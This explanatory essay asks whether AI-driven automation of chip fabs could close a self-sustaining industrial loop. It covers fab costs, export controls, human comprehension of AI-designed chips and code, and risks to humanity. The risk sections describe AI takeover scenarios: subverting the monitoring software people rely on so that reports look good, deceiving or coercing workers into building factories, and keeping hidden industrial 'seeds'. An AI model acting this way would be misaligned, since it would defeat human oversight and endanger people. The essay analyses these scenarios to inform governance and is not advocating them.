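Advanced fabs have become so expensive that few companies can afford them. According to Rock's law, an old rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a fab doubles every four years. More than twenty companies made leading-edge processors in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now. At Bernstein's price of $35 billion each, a thousand new fabs would cost $35 trillion, nearly a third of what the world produces in a year.

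Much of that price pays for people's work, both at the fab and at its suppliers, so robots could bring it down. But until the loop closed, investors would have to pay for each expansion, and fast progress could discourage them. Aghion and colleagues describe this problem for research. If new inventions replace old ones almost immediately, nobody earns enough from an invention to pay for the human part of the work, and progress can slow down. A fab owner could face a similar problem. If a $35 billion fab stays competitive for five years, its owner has to earn back $7 billion a year, but if better fabs made it obsolete after one year, the owner would have to earn back the whole $35 billion in that year. Older fabs do find other customers, but at lower prices.

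The loop also depends on demand for the chips. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that competition will always push safety aside, citing self-driving cars, where careful companies have done better than careless ones.

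Their argument applies best to demand. AI companies can keep buying chips only if customers or investors keep paying them, and slow adoption would limit what customers pay. The argument applies less well to fabs, because the decision to build them is made by a few dozen companies and governments rather than by the millions of businesses that have to decide how to use AI. Many of those companies and governments see chips as a matter of national security. In a fully closed loop, the owners could also use the new chips for their own AI research without selling anything.

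Some people expect competition between countries to defeat efforts to slow the loop, and they can cite a recent US decision as evidence. In October 2024 the United States exempted many government-subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review, largely because it feared falling behind other countries. Forethought expects countries such as China and Saudi Arabia to play a large part in a loop that includes chip production, because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules. If one country slowed its chip factories, others would have more reason to build theirs.

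Trade controls have had a larger effect. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools there since October 2022. Chinese companies have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, but at higher cost. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. TSMC began using EUV in volume production in 2019, so the controls may delay China by about ten years in this one technology. That would be a long delay for an industrial loop that could double every year or two. But the controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

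Governments could use the same control over tools to pause the loop deliberately. A pause would be easier to enforce on hardware than on software, which engineers can copy in seconds. A fab is a huge building that takes years to finish and needs machines from a handful of companies, so nobody could hide the construction of a thousand of them. However, every country that could supply the tools would have to agree to the pause, and a second source of EUV machines would make agreement harder. A pause would also do little to slow AI systems that were still improving their own software on existing chips.

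## Could people still understand what the loop produces?

Nobody can pause or steer a hardware loop without knowing what it is doing. Writers on the singularity often say that it would outpace human comprehension, which can mean any of three things: that people couldn't keep up with the rate of change, understand how the products work, or predict what comes next.

Each of these can happen without the other two. If robots built a hundred copies of an existing fab every year, inspectors might fall far behind, but engineers would still know what was in each one and how many to expect the next year. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and can predict their effects well, but researchers still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Meteorologists know the equations for moving air, and those equations don't change, but nobody can forecast a particular day's rain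 a month ahead. Hiring more inspectors would help with the fabs but not with the anaesthetics or the weather.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge made the best-known argument that people can't foresee what greater minds will do. He wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future much sooner.

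Vinge based the argument on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to a problem, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out ideas in their heads. Vinge thought that machines able to run such trials even faster would be as different from us as we are from other animals.

Vinge also distinguished minds that are only faster than ours from minds that are deeper. To illustrate speed, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free them. To illustrate depth, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought the difference was profound, and that most speculation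 about superintelligence considered only fast minds.

Speed alone supports only the claim about the rate of change. If an AI system thought like a person but a million times faster, it would have 114 years to think during a one-hour meeting of the people in charge. Those people would fall behind, but a patient engineer could eventually follow any one of its designs. If AI systems became deeper thinkers than people, their products might stay incomprehensible even if the systems all stopped work for a century, just as a dog can't understand a contract however long it studies one.

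Vinge used the factor of a million only as an illustration. A nerve cell fires at most several hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks several billion times, so the raw difference is even larger. But an AI system performs a huge number of operations to produce each word, which removes most of that speed advantage.

### What stays predictable

Critics have raised several objections to the idea of a wall, one of them mathematical. An exponential curve has no point where it breaks away from the past. The date at which it seems to turn upwards on a graph depends on the scale of the axis. If computing power doubles every year, a forecaster who can see three doublings ahead can always see three years ahead, however powerful computers have become.

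This reassurance fails if the loop speeds up. If the first doubling lasts a year and the growth rate doubles every three doublings, the first three doublings take about two years and five months. After ten doublings, the next three take only about twelve weeks. Even then, the period people can forecast would shrink gradually, so they would have less and less warning rather than suddenly lose all foresight on a particular day.

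The answer might also depend on whether people improve their own minds. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on the Extropians mailing list, where Mike Lorrey argued that the singularity is a horizon nobody ever reaches, because people who improve their minds can see further ahead and what they can't understand stays in the distance. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might see it that way. But he thought the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and too great for an ordinary mind to adapt to.

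Another objection is that people can predict a lot about a system without knowing the details. A person would have to play as well as a chess program to predict its every move, but anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner. Similarly, nobody can say what circuits an AI system might design in 2040, but they will need electricity and give off heat. Another member of the list had written to Robin Hanson that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

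In the same discussion, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the popular comparison of people with insects. Insects don't understand humans, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world that includes people. A butterfly avoids large animals, which works fairly well against people with nets. Lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about much greater minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

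Finney's comparison is less comforting than he made it sound. Insects evolved these instincts over many generations as the ones without them died, but people might meet a greater intelligence only once. The instincts also didn't prepare insects for chemical insecticides, one of the most important things people have done to them. Predicting some features of the future is likewise useful only if they include the important ones.

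Vinge eventually reduced his position to two milder claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. On this reading, the two sides are not far apart. For a hardware loop, it would mean that people could forecast the amount of computing power much better than what AI systems would do with it.

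In the same discussion, Vinge thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely was that no singularity would happen, because people would never get beyond ordinary software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. Human comprehension can therefore limit the loop, which can go no faster than engineers can follow unless somebody decides to build things that nobody has understood.

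### Nobody understands a whole processor

Companies already build things that no individual fully understands, such as computer chips. In the 1998 discussion that Finney and colleagues took part in, Damien Sullivan doubted that engineers could have designed the chips of the day without the help of earlier chips. He suggested that the design of Intel's Pentium Pro, for example, might exceed a person's attention span even with lots of paper. Its main chip had about 5.5 million transistors, and someone who looked at one every second, without sleeping, would finish in nine weeks. Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, which would take about 6,600 years.

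Sullivan argued that a large company is already a kind of superintelligence because it makes things too complicated for any of its members to understand. He had heard people describe the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel this way. He wrote that the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go.

Engineers manage this complexity by working in layers. People who design logic gates think about transistors, while people who design an adder, the circuit that adds two numbers, think about gates and can forget the transistors. Programmers write an instruction to add two numbers without knowing which adder will carry it out. Each layer has a specification of what it does, and engineers test the layer against it so that people working above don't have to look inside. No one understands the whole chip, but somebody understands each part and can explain it to the others.

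The method has gaps, as the security flaws called Meltdown and Spectre showed in 2018. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions are coming and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it throws the results away, as its specification requires. But the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can discover passwords and other secrets by timing the memory's responses. Intel had sold processors with such flaws since the mid-1990s. The layers met their specifications, but the specifications didn't cover timing, and hardly anyone had considered how the layers would interact.

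AI systems that design chips might keep the layers. Verkor's agents, for example, built their processor from ordinary modules, so an engineer can read any of them. But layers reduce performance, because each includes safety margins and hides details that the layer above could have exploited. A program that scores designs only on speed and power use will break the layering wherever that improves the score.

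### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Programs can already design parts of radio chips without using the customary building blocks. Besides transistors, these chips contain passive structures, pieces of metal whose shape determines how they filter, combine or redirect a signal. Engineers usually start from a textbook shape, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions. In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and elsewhere published a method in *Nature Communications* that instead starts from the behaviour the engineer wants and uses deep learning and a search program to find a shape that produces it.

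In this approach, called inverse design, the program divides the available area into a grid and decides which tiles to fill with metal. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles has 2³²⁴ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁷, and the textbook shapes are a tiny fraction of them. The patterns the program finds look like QR codes and meet their specifications. Engineers can predict their behaviour by simulation but find them hard to interpret, even though nothing is changing too fast for people to follow.

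This becomes a practical problem when a design fails. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) says that engineers have no established way to find out what went wrong if the search misses its target or a manufactured chip behaves differently from the simulation. An engineer who understands a coil knows that a longer one stores more magnetic energy, but in a layout that looks like a QR code, it isn't obvious which tile to change.

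Researchers have since made some progress in explaining the patterns. Zhou and Sengupta cite measurements of the electric fields above one such filter, which showed currents like those in coupled lines and stubs. Both are textbook components, so an unfamiliar shape can work in a familiar way. Design tools could also let engineers choose how strange a design may be. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating radio circuits, cites work from Sengupta's group on AI design with a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive".

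Zhou and Sengupta tried using AI to explain the patterns. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 each layout as rows of text, with no calculator, simulator or other tool. The model had to redraw the layout as an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary components that should behave the same way, and predict its response between 20 and 100 gigahertz. In all 22 layouts it correctly traced how the metal connected the inputs and outputs, and it overlooked only one stray tile. But it placed features of the response about 16% too low in frequency, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 gigahertz. Most of the error came from the circuits it drew, not from its arithmetic.

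The model could still repair circuits. Zhou and Sengupta gave it seven designs that had failed their specifications and allowed it to change up to twelve tiles in each, with five simulations to test the changes. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one design, it identified a metal plate connected only to ground and changed two tiles to connect the plate to the signal instead. It predicted that this would reduce the share of power lost from about 17% to 9%, and the simulation gave 10%.

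This is modest evidence that people could follow AI-made designs with another AI's help. The explanations use terms that engineers know, and a simulator can test them independently. But anyone who trusted them without testing would have been wrong about every 40-gigahertz design. Zhou and Sengupta didn't compare the model's edits with random changes given the same number of simulations, though the first edits it made, before seeing any results of its own changes, improved all seven designs. A grid of 324 tiles is also tiny compared with a processor.

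The experiment also gives a rough measure of the speed gap. A typical reading took the model 16 minutes, and it wrote about 110,000 tokens at a cost of $2.20. In ordinary English, that would be about 80,000 words, which a person would need nearly six hours to read. The model therefore wrote about twenty times as fast as people read. That is far below Vinge's factor of a million, but a company can run thousands of copies at once, and together they would write far more than one engineer could read.

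### Checking without understanding

People can often check a result that they don't understand. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without learning how to find the factors of another number. A check covers only what somebody has already thought to test, while understanding also helps people think of new questions and predict what would happen if they changed something. Before 2018, Intel's tests could confirm that its processors gave correct results, but nobody had designed the tests to detect secrets leaking through timing.

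#### Code and its reviewers

Software companies now have to decide how much of each to keep. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. Records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests show that the company met the target in the tenth month. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

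The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table combines this growth with the shares of changes that people reviewed, starting from 100 changes before the target. The results are approximate.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
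| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers looked at changes that people didn't, and the share of changes they looked at rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company's software did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change than to submit a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, breakdowns and future maintenance problems, so quality could have fallen in ways they did not detect.

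Their results support the claim that people can't keep up with the rate of change, at least in one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. A threefold increase in output was enough to push people out of much of the reviewing. The results don't show that people couldn't understand the code. The reviewers could probably have followed it with enough time, and the company could have hired more of them or accepted slower growth.

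Some companies have deliberately given up human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The paper also describes the opposing view that people must stay accountable and take part in every step. Chip companies have more reason than software companies to take the opposing view, because a bug in a finished chip can require another tape-out.

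#### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can check results more strictly by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks each step of a Lean proof against the rules of logic. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. A human referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need about fourteen years to get through them all.

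In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not verify everything. In 2014 Hales and his collaborators completed a version that a computer could check from start to finish. The computer check settled whether the proof was right, but it didn't make the argument easier to follow.

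The OpenAI manuscripts show that a model can write mathematics faster than people can referee it, and that a computer can do part of the refereeing. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without a formal proof may contain errors. Even when a result has a formal proof, somebody who knows the subject has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof. The manuscripts don't show that the proofs are incomprehensible, and mathematicians may find that many rely on familiar ideas once they have had time to study them.

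Checks like this could let people accept far more AI hardware designs than they could read. A company could require a proof that each new processor carries out its instructions correctly. But such a proof would not have revealed Spectre unless the specification had covered timing. As AI systems did more of the design, more would depend on people knowing what to put in the specification.

### Factories are easier to follow

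The hardware loop may be easier to follow than the software loop because factories are large and slow to build. An AI company can change its software overnight without outsiders noticing, but it could not hide a new fab. Journalists have followed Terafab from its permits to its foundations. Outsiders who knew how many EUV machines chipmakers had ordered could also estimate how much the world's output of advanced chips might grow.

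This helps people keep track of the number of factories, but it helps much less with tracking what they make. A fab can switch to a new chip without looking any different from outside. The manufacturing process could also become harder to understand. An AI system that adjusted a thousand steps at once might raise yields without anyone understanding why.

Being able to see factories would also help less if the software loop had already produced AI that people couldn't understand. Forethought expects automation to reach software before chip production, so the AI systems that planned the first robot-built fabs might already be far more capable than today's. During three years of construction, a system that worked a hundred times as fast as a person could do three hundred years of thinking, and the company could run many copies of it. People could watch the building go up and still have little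 idea what the AI planned to do with the chips. If later factories took only weeks to build, people would also find it hard to keep track of the construction.

The order of events could also make AI systems easier to understand. If the software loop stalled for lack of computing power, as some economists expect, AI systems would still be fairly similar to the ones researchers know when the hardware loop began. Researchers could then study the systems already running during the years it took to build each generation of fabs.

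## How would a closed hardware loop change the risk of catastrophe?

AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. A closed hardware loop would end that dependence, so a hostile or indifferent system would have one less practical reason to keep people alive. Fast industrial growth could also ruin the environment or let one state or company dominate the rest, even if every AI system did what its owners wanted.

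### Human dependence as a safeguard

If everyone died tomorrow, AI systems would soon stop running. Power stations would start to shut down within hours or days, and data centres typically store only enough diesel for a few days. A data centre with its own solar panels might run for longer, but its chips and pumps would eventually fail, and no machine could replace them without human help.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems, with all their chips, factories, power supplies and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. To last beyond a few rounds of a closed loop, such a population would have to find new materials when the old ones ran out, and survive solar storms and the heat and pollution from its own industry.

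Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown among the fears in the public debate. A system that copied itself onto stolen servers would not be self-sufficient, because it would still run on chips that people made and electricity that people supplied.

The argument that self-sufficiency is dangerous starts with the premise that an AI system needs working hardware to pursue almost any long-term goal. As long as people supply that hardware, killing everyone would also end the system, so a system that understood this would have a reason not to do it. Once robots supply the hardware, that reason disappears. This would remove one obstacle for a system that wanted to harm people, but the argument doesn't establish that any system would want to.

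Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He cites a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements six years ago. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, probably because of repairs, human labour and thin profits.

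Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the industry's knowledge is unwritten. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Chipmakers have a strong incentive to automate, but they also guard their data closely. Lee's view fits the present state of fabs better, while Cotra's forecast depends on AI making robotics advance much faster than it has so far.

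### Harm before closure

An AI system that still needed people could do enormous harm. Cotra thinks AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work. They could also become self-sufficient partly by deceiving or coercing people into building the factories they lacked.

People might do this work willingly. Carl Shulman, whose research led to some of Tom Davidson's work on the speed of AI progress, described one way this could happen in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. AI would first direct workers through headsets to convert car factories to make robots. Shulman estimates that the car industry handles enough material for a billion human-sized robots a year. That is roughly right by weight, since 60 million cars of 1.5 tonnes weigh as much as a billion robots of 90 kilograms. However, precision gears would run short long before steel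 did. Once robots outnumbered people and worked around the clock, human manual labor would hardly matter.

Cotra replies to the objection about early harm that an AI system would have to be self-sufficient before it killed the last person, or it would destroy itself too. This is a good reply for a system that plans ahead and aims to keep running. It doesn't apply to a system that misjudges how much it depends on people or doesn't aim to preserve itself, or to a person who uses AI to build a weapon. It also covers only human extinction. An AI system could survive a pandemic that killed billions if enough skilled workers were left.

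Cotra guesses that AI systems currently depend on tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be only 1% of the world's population. The true number is higher because those workers also need farmers, doctors and teachers, but it still doesn't include everyone.

The number of people needed would also fall long before it reached zero. Cotra worries most about the point when thousands or hundreds of people would be enough, because an AI system might then be able to coerce that many or find willing helpers. Lee doubts that a few thousand could do the job, since a mine in Chile would need someone there to handle whatever its robots couldn't. But he thinks a society of workers who follow an AI system's instructions through earpieces could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. AI's dependence on people would therefore weaken as a safeguard over many years, and might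 fail as one before the loop closed.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to bring about than many people assume. A May 2025 RAND report that he co-wrote lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among the things an AI system would need to cause extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system in control of society could keep people working until robots were ready to replace them. If so, dependence on people would only delay extinction, though the delay would give people a chance to regain control.

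### Seeds and mutual destruction

Countries with nuclear weapons avoid attacking each other partly because both sides would be destroyed. Shulman told Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) that the threat of destruction might deter AI systems less. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a system during training, so the resulting system might not care much whether any particular copy survived. Its goals could outlast a war if some copies remained, along with enough equipment to rebuild industry, which Shulman calls a seed. An AI system with a few hidden seeds could therefore start a war that destroyed everything else.

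A seed could be inefficient as long as it made parts faster than they wore out. If it lost 10% of its machinery a year and could build 12%, it would grow by 2% a year and double in 35 years. That is much slower than the loops in most forecasts, but a system without human competitors would have time to grow that slowly.

Shulman calls a seed "a very extreme technological demand", because with present technology it would have to be very large. A closed loop could exist without one. If the loop depended on factories all over the world, a nuclear war would cripple it along with human society. Even NASA's 100-ton lunar factory might have needed chips from Earth, so a seed that could make advanced chips is probably much further off than a loop that spans world industry.

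A system without a seed would have to build one, or its own industry, before people stopped it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, calls chip fabs the main difficulty and guesses that construction might take around a year. This looks far too short, since people need two to three years to build one fab even when others supply the tools. The post also concedes that hiding the work could be difficult, because the infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the world economy.

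But secrecy might not be necessary. In one case Shulman describes, AI systems first gain control of the software that people use to monitor them. All the reports look good, so companies and governments keep building robots, fabs and automated weapons. A government might discover the problem only when its army ignores an order. The decisive failure is in computer security and happens before the loop closes, but the loop then makes it much harder to reverse. Forethought adds that faster industrial growth could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of doing so require control of new physical infrastructure.

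### Would an indifferent system leave room for people?

A system that bore no ill will towards people might still want the land and energy they use. The web page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that if people rush to create AI smarter than themselves, the most likely outcome is that the AI will consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

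Others think a system that cared about people even slightly would spare them. In the discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, one participant defines slight caring as being willing to use between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. That might be enough to spare people if the system had access to space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A system that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet alone.

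Leaving the Earth alone would require the system to give up much more while industry was still confined to it, which is when the loop would first close. The argument also assumes that the system cares a little about people. If it doesn't care at all, even a tiny sacrifice is a reason not to spare them. A closed loop affects only how much AI systems would lose by doing without people. Whether the systems would care about people depends on how developers train them.

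### Outgrowing everyone else

Industrial growth could concentrate power even if every AI system obeyed its owners. Shulman argues that if one great power expanded its robot industry and another did not, the second would be helpless, because factories that multiply quickly can also make weapons quickly. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could gain such a lead through economic growth alone.

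If two economies double at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson's argument requires growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, such as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the pace. In this equation, an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the rate. The table shows two economies that don't trade or copy from each other, with k chosen so that the larger one would reach infinity after ten years.

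| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |

The smaller economy nearly doubles and still becomes insignificant.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to win on its own. Davidson thinks this is possible for a country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Its output would go from a third of everyone else's to eight-thirds.)

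No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also be expensive. For example, Davidson says the United States would have to rediscover ASML's technology before it could make more advanced chips. He thinks a leading country might accept a temporary loss, or reduce trade gradually, if it expected to dominate afterwards. China's long effort to replace EUV machines suggests that the loss might last longer for a hardware loop.

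Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Other countries could steal designs, take apart robots they had bought, or train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's systems. American AI might also show German workers how to build robots in German factories, so that much of the new industry would be outside the United States from the start. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop copying. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries.

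A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that rivals would copy far less once AI did all the research, because no human employee would have secrets to leak. The reader thought even a small nation with a long enough lead could then win if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. The point about leaks is reasonable for software, but a small nation that wanted to multiply fabs would need foreign ore, tools and chemicals, so an embargo would be a serious threat.

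### Would a longer supply chain spread power?

Forethought expects power to be spread more widely if the loop needs the whole supply chain than if it runs on software alone. A company could win a race in software with the chips and algorithms it already had. Progress in chip technology would also require cooperation from firms in countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. Fully automating chip production would involve mines, builders and power companies in many more countries, including China and the Gulf states.

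This describes the beginning of such a loop better than its end. A supplier has power only as long as nobody else can do its job, and a company that owned a fully closed loop would need no outside suppliers. The software loop will probably come first, so a few AI companies might already control the systems that run everyone else's factories. Davidson also asks whether such companies could use their profits to buy most of the world's physical capital.

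Even if power is spread among countries, a few people could still hold most of it within a country. Governments now need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, but robots and obedient AI systems could replace them. Davidson warns that a small group might use AI to automate a government and so keep control after a coup. Forethought also thinks that authoritarian countries might have an advantage in fast industrial expansion.

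A balance of power also carries a risk. Shulman points out that a country with a lead of a year or two could delay a dangerous step, such as building a robot army, without falling behind. If its rivals were close behind, it might take the step for fear that they would do so first.

### Land, heat and gases

An industry that doubled every year would soon have large effects on the environment. People use about 20 terawatts of power. A solar farm in a sunny place produces roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night. If energy use doubled three times, to 160 terawatts, solar farms supplying all of it would cover 16 million square kilometres, about as much as all the world's cropland. Builders could use deserts and the sea first, and better technology would reduce the energy needed for each product. But owners of profitable robots could outbid farmers for land, and a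 country that prevented this would risk falling behind others that allowed it.

Nuclear and fossil power take less land but add heat. After six to seven doublings, that heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Shulman notes that humanity uses less than a thousandth of what he calls the Earth's "heat envelope". That leaves room for about ten doublings, but the last few would be very hard on people and crops.

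Machines could tolerate conditions that people can't, so a self-sufficient industry would have less reason to stop. Voters and governments could still restrain it as long as they controlled it.

Deliberate damage is also possible. According to The Sociable, the RAND report considers the mass manufacture of extremely strong greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat", though it is unclear how AI would help. RAND's researchers thought this could not happen by accident and that an attacker would have to hide the work. Chip factories already use small amounts of such gases, including sulphur hexafluoride, which warms the planet more than 20,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. Automated chemical plants would make large-scale production easier to hide, because there would be fewer workers to notice it.

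### Runaway nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned about machines the size of bacteria that could copy themselves from ordinary matter. He imagined one that makes a copy every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of raw material, which Drexler knew they would. He worried that tough, fast-spreading machines might consume the living world before anyone could stop them, a scenario known as "grey goo".

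Chris Phoenix and Drexler revised this picture in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). They argued that tiny machines could make products, including more machines like themselves, while fixed inside a factory that supplied special chemicals, power and instructions. Such machines would not need to move around or feed on natural materials, so a fault could not make them spread out of control. Someone could still build free-living replicators on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler wanted to ban them. But they thought building such replicators would be difficult and not very useful, and they were more worried about cheap mass production of weapons.

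Their argument also applies to larger machines. A robot that needs chips from a fab can't replicate on its own in a forest, but a whole industry could still expand into the forest if whoever controlled it ordered it.

### What could governments control?

Shulman thinks the present supply chain protects people mainly by giving them a chance to regulate AI worldwide before a dangerous loop begins. Fabs are also too large to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large amounts of it are easy to detect and count, a supplier can refuse to sell it, and only a few companies make the necessary chips and tools.

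Chips are much harder to keep track of once they leave the fab. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could help locate its chips by timing their communication with its servers. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in a fibre-optic cable, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Such a check could confirm that a chip was in roughly the right country, but it couldn't show what the chip was doing.

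An international agreement would also need ways to check how countries use their chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices connected to them, and protection for staff who report violations. If a country got past one layer, another might still catch it. But many of these technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested, and the researchers warn that governments could abuse them.

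In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development of superhuman AI, proposed a stricter approach. Their draft agreement would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would also monitor chip production. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a charger for an electric car. Nobody could find such a cluster by looking for its power supply, so the agreement would depend heavily on controlling new chips at the fab.

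This control would weaken as production became automated. Factories would have fewer workers who could report a violation or refuse to take part. If robots could build chipmaking tools, ASML and its suppliers could no longer control access to them. Factories might also use older technology that is easier to copy, making more chips to compensate for their slower speed.

If the hardware loop were closed, inspectors enforcing a freeze on chip industries would have to find even small hidden operations. Suppose countries agreed to such a freeze but one of them hid 1% of its industry. Today the hidden part could not build new fabs without outside tools, and its machines would wear out. In a closed loop, it could grow. If it doubled every year, it would match the other 99% after about 6.6 years. If it doubled every six weeks, it would do so after about nine months.

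Governments would therefore benefit from knowing how close the loop is to closing. Cotra suggests mapping the whole chain that supports AI, from mines to power stations, and counting how many people it still needs each year. Her figure of tens of millions is a guess, which she would like researchers to replace with a measurement.
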